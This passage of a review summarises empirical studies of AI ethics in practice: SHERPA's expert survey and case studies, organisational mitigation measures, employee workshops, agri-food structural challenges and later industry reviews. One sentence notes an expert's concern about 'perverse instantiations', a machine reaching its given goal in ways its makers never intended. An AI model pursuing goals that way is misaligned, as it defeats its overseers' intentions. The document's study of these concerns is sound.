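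The authors say their cases are not representative, which is a fair response to the complaint that the sample is small. But the objections to the literature review and to the sorting by time would remain even with a hundred cases.

### What did a panel of experts say?

SHERPA's Delphi survey provides a partial check because its first round used open questions without a checklist. For the *Delphi Study Report*, Santiago, Stahl and colleagues (2020) invited 231 experts, mainly through the project's stakeholder board, contacts and partners. They received 41 usable sets of answers in the first round, which closed in January 2020. The panel was meant to include policymakers, technologists, business people and campaigners as well as academics, so it does not represent academic opinion alone.

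The first question asked for the three most important ethical or human rights issues. After moving a few misplaced answers, the team analysed 42 responses to it. The table shows some of these responses alongside the case-study counts.

| Issue | Experts who named it (of 42) | Cases in which it arose (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 19 | 9 |
| Privacy | 17 | 10 |
| Bias or discrimination | 17 | 6 |
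| Loss of human decision-making (autonomy in the cases) | 12 | 2 |
| Accountability and liability (responsibility in the cases) | 9 | 5 |
| Jobs | 3 | 4 |
| Security | 2 | 9 |

The two columns measure different things, since the experts had to choose and the case studies recorded anything that came up. Even so, the issues rank differently. Security was among the most common issues in the organisations, but almost no expert put it in the top three. Many experts feared that machines would push people out of important decisions. Autonomy arose in only two cases, although the match is loose, because only four of the 12 experts described their concern in terms of autonomy. The insurance interviewee saw less human judgement as an advantage, because the system reduced the flaws in that judgement. This disagreement between experts and practitioners is sharper than any that Ryan and colleagues report.

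Two experts raised what the report calls the "awakening" of AI, its label for machine consciousness, superintelligence and related concerns. A third mentioned "perverse instantiations", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for cases in which a machine achieves the goal it was given in a way its makers never intended. The team filed this answer under unforeseeable impacts. Only three of the 42 experts raised such concerns, though no checklist had steered them away from the subject. The survey is therefore better evidence than the interviews that long-term questions were a low priority for people working on AI ethics in Europe at the time. But the survey allowed each expert only three answers, so it cannot show how many others were also worried about them.

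For the second round, in 2020, the team combined the experts' answers with issues from the case studies and other parts of the project into a list of 39. Usable ratings came back from 26 people, who scored each issue from 1 to 5 for the number of people affected, the impact on individuals and the likelihood of public debate. Misuse of personal data had the highest average, at 4.05, followed by lack of privacy at 3.96. "Awakening" had the fifth lowest average, at 3.01, although it ranked fourth for likelihood of public debate.

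Santiago and colleagues suggest that respondents rejected superintelligence in favour of problems they saw as current. The wording of the scale may have contributed to its low score. A low score for reach meant that an issue "affects few (or no) individuals", so even an expert who thought superintelligence a grave future danger had reason to score it low.

The ranking is too unreliable for close comparisons, since all 39 averages lie between 2.81 and 4.05, and two of the items, "power relations" and "power asymmetries", had identical descriptions. The second round also cannot independently confirm the case studies, because some of the issues on its list came from them.

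## What did the organisations do about these issues, and do later studies agree?

Ryan and his co-authors left mitigation out of their 2021 comparison and covered it in a companion paper, led by Bernd Stahl, on the same ten cases. Mitigation here means anything that prevents or reduces an ethical problem, from a law to a technical safeguard. Stahl and colleagues found that the organisations knew about the AI ethics debate and wanted to act, but used only a small part of the mitigation measures proposed in the literature.

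### What had others proposed?

Stahl and his co-authors cite a 2020 review that counted 106 mitigation strategies. They describe the most widely discussed ones, at three levels:

- **Policy** includes laws on data protection, liability and intellectual property, the regulators who enforce them, and wider measures such as tax and welfare.
- **Guidance** includes ethics guidelines, professional codes, technical standards, certification, and design methods that build in privacy from the start.
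- **Corporate governance** is what an organisation does through its own management, such as risk management, impact assessments, corporate social responsibility and commitments to human rights.

Data protection law, design methods and impact assessments can all apply to the same project. If an employer wants to track how staff move around an office, the law limits what data it may collect, developers can use a design method to find ways to collect less, and an impact assessment can make managers consider the risks before they start.

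### What did the ten organisations do?

The team sorted what it heard in the interviews into five groups.

| Group | Example | What the interviews provide |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness and reflection | Ethics review boards, codes of ethics, a decision to avoid personal data (CS2, CS4) | Reported practices |
| Technical approaches | Outside experts who test the agricultural software for weaknesses (CS3), fake phishing emails to telecoms staff (CS8) | Reported practices |
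| Human oversight | The view that farm software still needs a knowledgeable person beside it (CS3) | Mostly opinions about what is needed |
| Ethics training and education | Technologists with no background in ethics (CS1, CS8, CS9) | Mostly evidence that training was missing |
| Balancing competing goods | The view that a company may keep its processes secret but should publish its principles (CS10) | Mostly opinions about trade-offs |

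Stahl and colleagues call all five groups "mitigation strategies", but only the first two consist mainly of things the organisations did. Under human oversight, they report that interviewees proposed adequate oversight and procedures for accountability, but they don't describe an arrangement in which a named person checks the system's output and can overrule it. Under training, they mostly describe a lack of it. Software designers had to decide which data to collect and how reliable a system should be, but people with their skills rarely had any training in ethical analysis. The technologists in the three cases were still well aware of privacy concerns.

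The technical measures were the most concrete. Besides the k-anonymity rule in Amsterdam, they included encryption in three cases and government-supported secure storage in one. These measures all protect data, but they do not address most of the 26 issues, because a system with secure data can still discriminate or put people out of work. The interviewees who knew most about computer security, in the brain research project and the telecoms cybersecurity department, were more cautious about relying on technical solutions.

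The evidence for awareness and reflection is weaker than the list of practices suggests. An interviewee can truthfully say that an ethics board exists, but the paper does not report whether any board changed or stopped a project.

### How much did the organisations leave out?

Interviewees seldom mentioned risk management or data governance as ways of dealing with ethical issues. Those in private companies said little about corporate social responsibility, and almost nobody described privacy as a human right. Stahl and colleagues conclude that the organisations used "only a fraction" of the possible strategies.

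This comparison is somewhat unfair to the organisations. The list includes legislation, new regulators and tax policy, which a start-up or a telecoms company cannot introduce. Many of the other strategies are alternatives, so no organisation would need all of them. A fairer test would identify the guidance and governance strategies that suited each organisation and check which ones it used. The interview guide had no question about this.

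The authors recognise that the organisations may have had governance that did not come up in the interviews. Interviewees may not have connected it with ethics, or their anonymisation and security testing may have been part of it. This is likely in at least some cases, because the GDPR already required an impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data, and a large company usually has a risk department even if its digital farming team does not mention it. The finding on human rights also needs qualifying, because the Austrian start-up had a human rights policy, and Stahl and his co-authors themselves describe its efforts.

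Their other caveat is that the people who agreed to talk may have been unusually interested in ethics and "ahead of the curve". If so, typical organisations probably did less than the ten studied. On the other hand, the study would understate what those ten did if interviewees left some governance unmentioned. It is therefore weak evidence of how much organisations were doing, but better evidence that they concentrated their efforts on data protection, where their legal duties were clearest.

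### What happens when employees object?

In the case studies, people described their current employer to researchers who were going to write about it. A later SHERPA study, *An AI ethics 'David and Goliath'* (Ryan, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2022), gave its participants more freedom to criticise. The researchers held three online workshops in June and July 2021, each lasting three hours. The 19 participants, 15 men and four women, were personal contacts of the project partners, and most worked on AI in cybersecurity or the media. In pairs, they described the value that mattered most to them at work and an event that had tested it. They then discussed how to design an imaginary social media platform and whether to fund it through targeted advertising or a fee.

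Most participants started with technical robustness, which many interviewees in 2018 had also treated as a main route to ethical AI. Their reasons were often practical, such as making the project succeed and avoiding fines. Several said organisations cared only about what was legal. Most disliked the pressure to work fast and take shortcuts, which one participant considered especially hard on junior developers.

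Two participants had left jobs over ethics. One felt that their company was building its business on "the ignorance of our customers", who did not understand what they were buying. The other objected to their employer's use of flawed research, spent about six months trying to change this, and then resigned. Both thought the conflicts were avoidable.

One of these participants rejected a general responsibility to protect vulnerable users as too vague. According to the paper's participant numbering, this was the same person who had resigned over the treatment of customers.

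Ryan and colleagues describe their study as one of "large tech companies" but do not name the participants' employers or give their size. Their evidence about large companies comes from the press. In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work for the Pentagon, and Google halted the contract. A similar number protested after the departure of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who Google maintains resigned. They were joined by 4,000 people from outside the company, but Google did not give way. The workshops add two first-hand accounts of a conflict that the case studies missed, but they cannot show how common it is.

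The authors recommend ethics officers and review committees inside companies, and ombudsmen and whistle-blower protection outside them. The second resignation supports the outside measures more than the internal ones, because that employer had ignored the objection for months and could have ignored an internal committee too.

### Which problems are beyond a single organisation?

Stahl and colleagues noted in 2021 that some issues are visible only across a whole society, and that organisations often regard them as outside their remit. In *AI through the looking glass*, Ryan, de Roo and colleagues (2024) asked directly about such issues, which they call structural challenges. These are patterns of inequality that large social processes produce without anyone directing or intending them. For example, a developer might train crop-advice software mostly on data from large industrial farms. The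 software could then steer smallholders towards industrial methods without anyone intending it.

The study took place at a conference in the Netherlands on 13 November 2023. Thirty-two people who worked on AI in food and farming each joined one of four parallel one-hour workshops. Academics were the largest group, and only three participants considered themselves AI experts. After a presentation on structural challenges, participants wrote down which challenges came to mind and how to address them, then discussed their answers.

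Of the participants, 56% had a positive view of AI in their sector and 9% had a negative one. They still listed many problems. Poorer countries might not be able to afford the technology, large farms might pull further ahead of small ones, and a few technology companies might control the market. Farmers might also lose the skills to manage without AI. Proposed remedies included breaking up large companies, subsidising diverse farming methods and giving farmers' cooperatives a bigger role.

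The researchers also counted the coded passages by subject. Economic matters accounted for 35 of the problems and 14 of the solutions, while technology accounted for 14 problems and 34 solutions. Participants often answered problems about money and market power with technical proposals, such as open-source software or new ways to share data. Ryan and colleagues criticise this tendency, but acknowledge that it may partly reflect the number of computer scientists among the participants.

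The facilitators introduced the subject and then asked for examples, so the long list of structural problems is weak evidence of how much they worry people in practice. The emphasis on economics is more informative, because no workshop was about economics and the presentations did not stress it. The concern about companies' power over farmers came mainly from the literature in Ryan's 2018 agriculture case, but the participants raised it themselves in 2023. However, they were mostly academics, and the few negative views of AI all came from academia, so the workshops do not show that people in agribusiness had come to share the concern.

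Ryan and his co-authors conclude that ethics guidelines for developers are not enough. This is convincing for the problems they list, because a developer can correct unbalanced training data but cannot stop one supplier from dominating the market.

### Has practice changed since 2018?

Ryan led both of these studies, and both used workshops. The broadest independent evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of practitioners in companies.

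The review supports much of what Stahl and colleagues reported. Privacy came first in all four studies that compared practitioners' priorities. European practitioners were more aware of ethical issues than those elsewhere, often because of the GDPR. More than 120 of the 161 papers found that practitioners lacked the knowledge or training they needed, so the gap in the training group persisted and was not limited to SHERPA's cases. A similar number reported that companies gave ethics work a lower priority than building and releasing products.

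Corporate governance seems to have changed more. In studies from before 2023, a few committed individuals usually did the work, often without any formal process. Later studies describe specialist jobs, internal audits, steering committees and routine tests for unfair results. In some companies, good documentation counts towards an employee's performance targets. SHERPA's interviewees seldom mentioned measures of this kind.

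Part of this change may come from the choice of participants. Once companies have fairness specialists, researchers can recruit them, and these specialists will describe more developed procedures than the general software teams in earlier studies did. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the samples differ in one such comparison. Vaast's study avoids this problem because the same 26 people gave interviews in 2020 and 2023. They thought their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously. This supports the trend in attitudes but does not measure what companies did.

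The review also excludes studies that cover only the public sector, so it provides little evidence about cities like Amsterdam. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft sells AI and publishes its own fairness software.

#### Who is responsible?

At the software company in Cyprus, designers and developers bore much of the responsibility for ethical technology. *Implementing AI ethics in practice and the question of ’who?’* (AI and Ethics, December 2025) examines how companies divide this work. The researchers interviewed managers and developers at three companies, each of which took a different approach. Interviewees also described how they expected the work to be organised in future and how they thought it ideally should be. From the interviews, the researchers developed a framework of four general ways to assign roles and responsibilities. The differences between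 the companies show that there is no standard arrangement, but the sample is too small to establish which one works best.

Another study suggests that many companies have yet to settle the question. In *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) held structured one-hour interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK. Their employers ranged from a firm of 10 to 50 people to one of more than 100,000, and all already used AI in their core business. Ten of the 15 professionals saw a need for clearer lines of responsibility, and ten described departments that did not communicate well. Only three mentioned AI councils or steering committees.

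The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks and included no machine-learning engineers, so the figures cannot be compared directly with those in the review. The figures still give reason to doubt that formal governance had become normal outside the companies that researchers study most.

### What have generative AI and the EU AI Act changed?

Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, has made some older problems harder. A bank that uses AI to accept or reject loan applications can check for fairness by comparing acceptance rates between groups. A chatbot is harder to check because it can give countless different answers, and it is often unclear which groups an answer might harm. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners struggle to define a "fair output" for generative systems. Designers and policy staff also find these systems more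 opaque than earlier AI.

Many organisations now build on a model that another company has trained, so they have less control over the data and know less about it. The brain research project already had this problem in 2018, and reliance on suppliers makes it more common. Ten of the 15 professionals who spoke to McCormack and colleagues said they had to have blind faith in other companies' compliance. Thirteen thought organisations were rushing to adopt AI without properly considering the risks.

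The EU's AI Act, which sets legal requirements for AI systems according to their risk, entered into force in August 2024, and its provisions were scheduled to take effect over 36 months. It began to affect companies before most provisions applied. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners cite current and expected laws to persuade managers to pay for ethical work. The GDPR had a similar effect in some of SHERPA's cases.

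The people McCormack and colleagues interviewed were less sure what the new law required. Five were confused about its specific effects, and 11 saw a lack of standards for trustworthy AI. Seven thought that fines and orders to stop an activity helped at least somewhat to control companies. Five, all among those seven, worried that fines were too low or ineffective, so they probably thought penalties were too weak. Two said that auditors were under financial pressure to approve a company's compliance.

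A legal duty does not guarantee good work either. In finance, recruitment and healthcare, where privacy or discrimination laws already applied, Deng and colleagues found companies that formally required fairness tests but rarely gave staff the expertise to do them. More than 100 of the papers they reviewed reported that guidelines and tools were too general for practitioners' work.

Ryan has worked on this last problem in agriculture. In *Ethical, Legal and Social Aspects (ELSA) for AI*, he, van Hilten and colleagues present 25 questions for developers and organisations. They developed the questions because laws such as the AI Act apply to every sector and give little advice on any one of them. The questions cover matters that general guidelines often omit, such as the effects on farm animals. The team tried them on a system that detects udder infections in cows and on a crop robot. They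 used these trials to improve the questions, and did not test whether using them leads to better products.

There is still little evidence about the effects of enforcing the AI Act. McCormack and colleagues expected it would take several years to have enough enforcement decisions and court cases to learn from, and the 2026 review covers studies only up to August 2025.

### Do practitioners now raise long-term risks?

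Interviewees in 2018 mentioned long-term questions only occasionally and in passing, and later studies do not report a clear change. The wider concerns McCormack and colleagues record are energy use, political radicalisation, social inequality and the loss of culture. Long-term risk is not a main theme of the 2026 review either.

The closest example comes from the agri-food workshops, where participants feared that farming would become so dependent on AI that a power failure or cyberattack could endanger the whole food supply, with farmers no longer able to return to older methods. This danger is large and lasting, but it would come from people relying on fallible systems, not from machines that surpass human intelligence. Ryan and colleagues mention "existential risk", meaning a threat to humanity's survival, only to say that news coverage of it had not made their participants very negative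 about AI.

The researchers did not set out to investigate long-term risks. McCormack and colleagues organised their findings around seven EU principles for trustworthy AI, none of which concerns superintelligence. Ryan's workshops were about a social media platform in 2021 and farming in 2023. As in 2018, participants therefore had little reason to bring up long-term risks.
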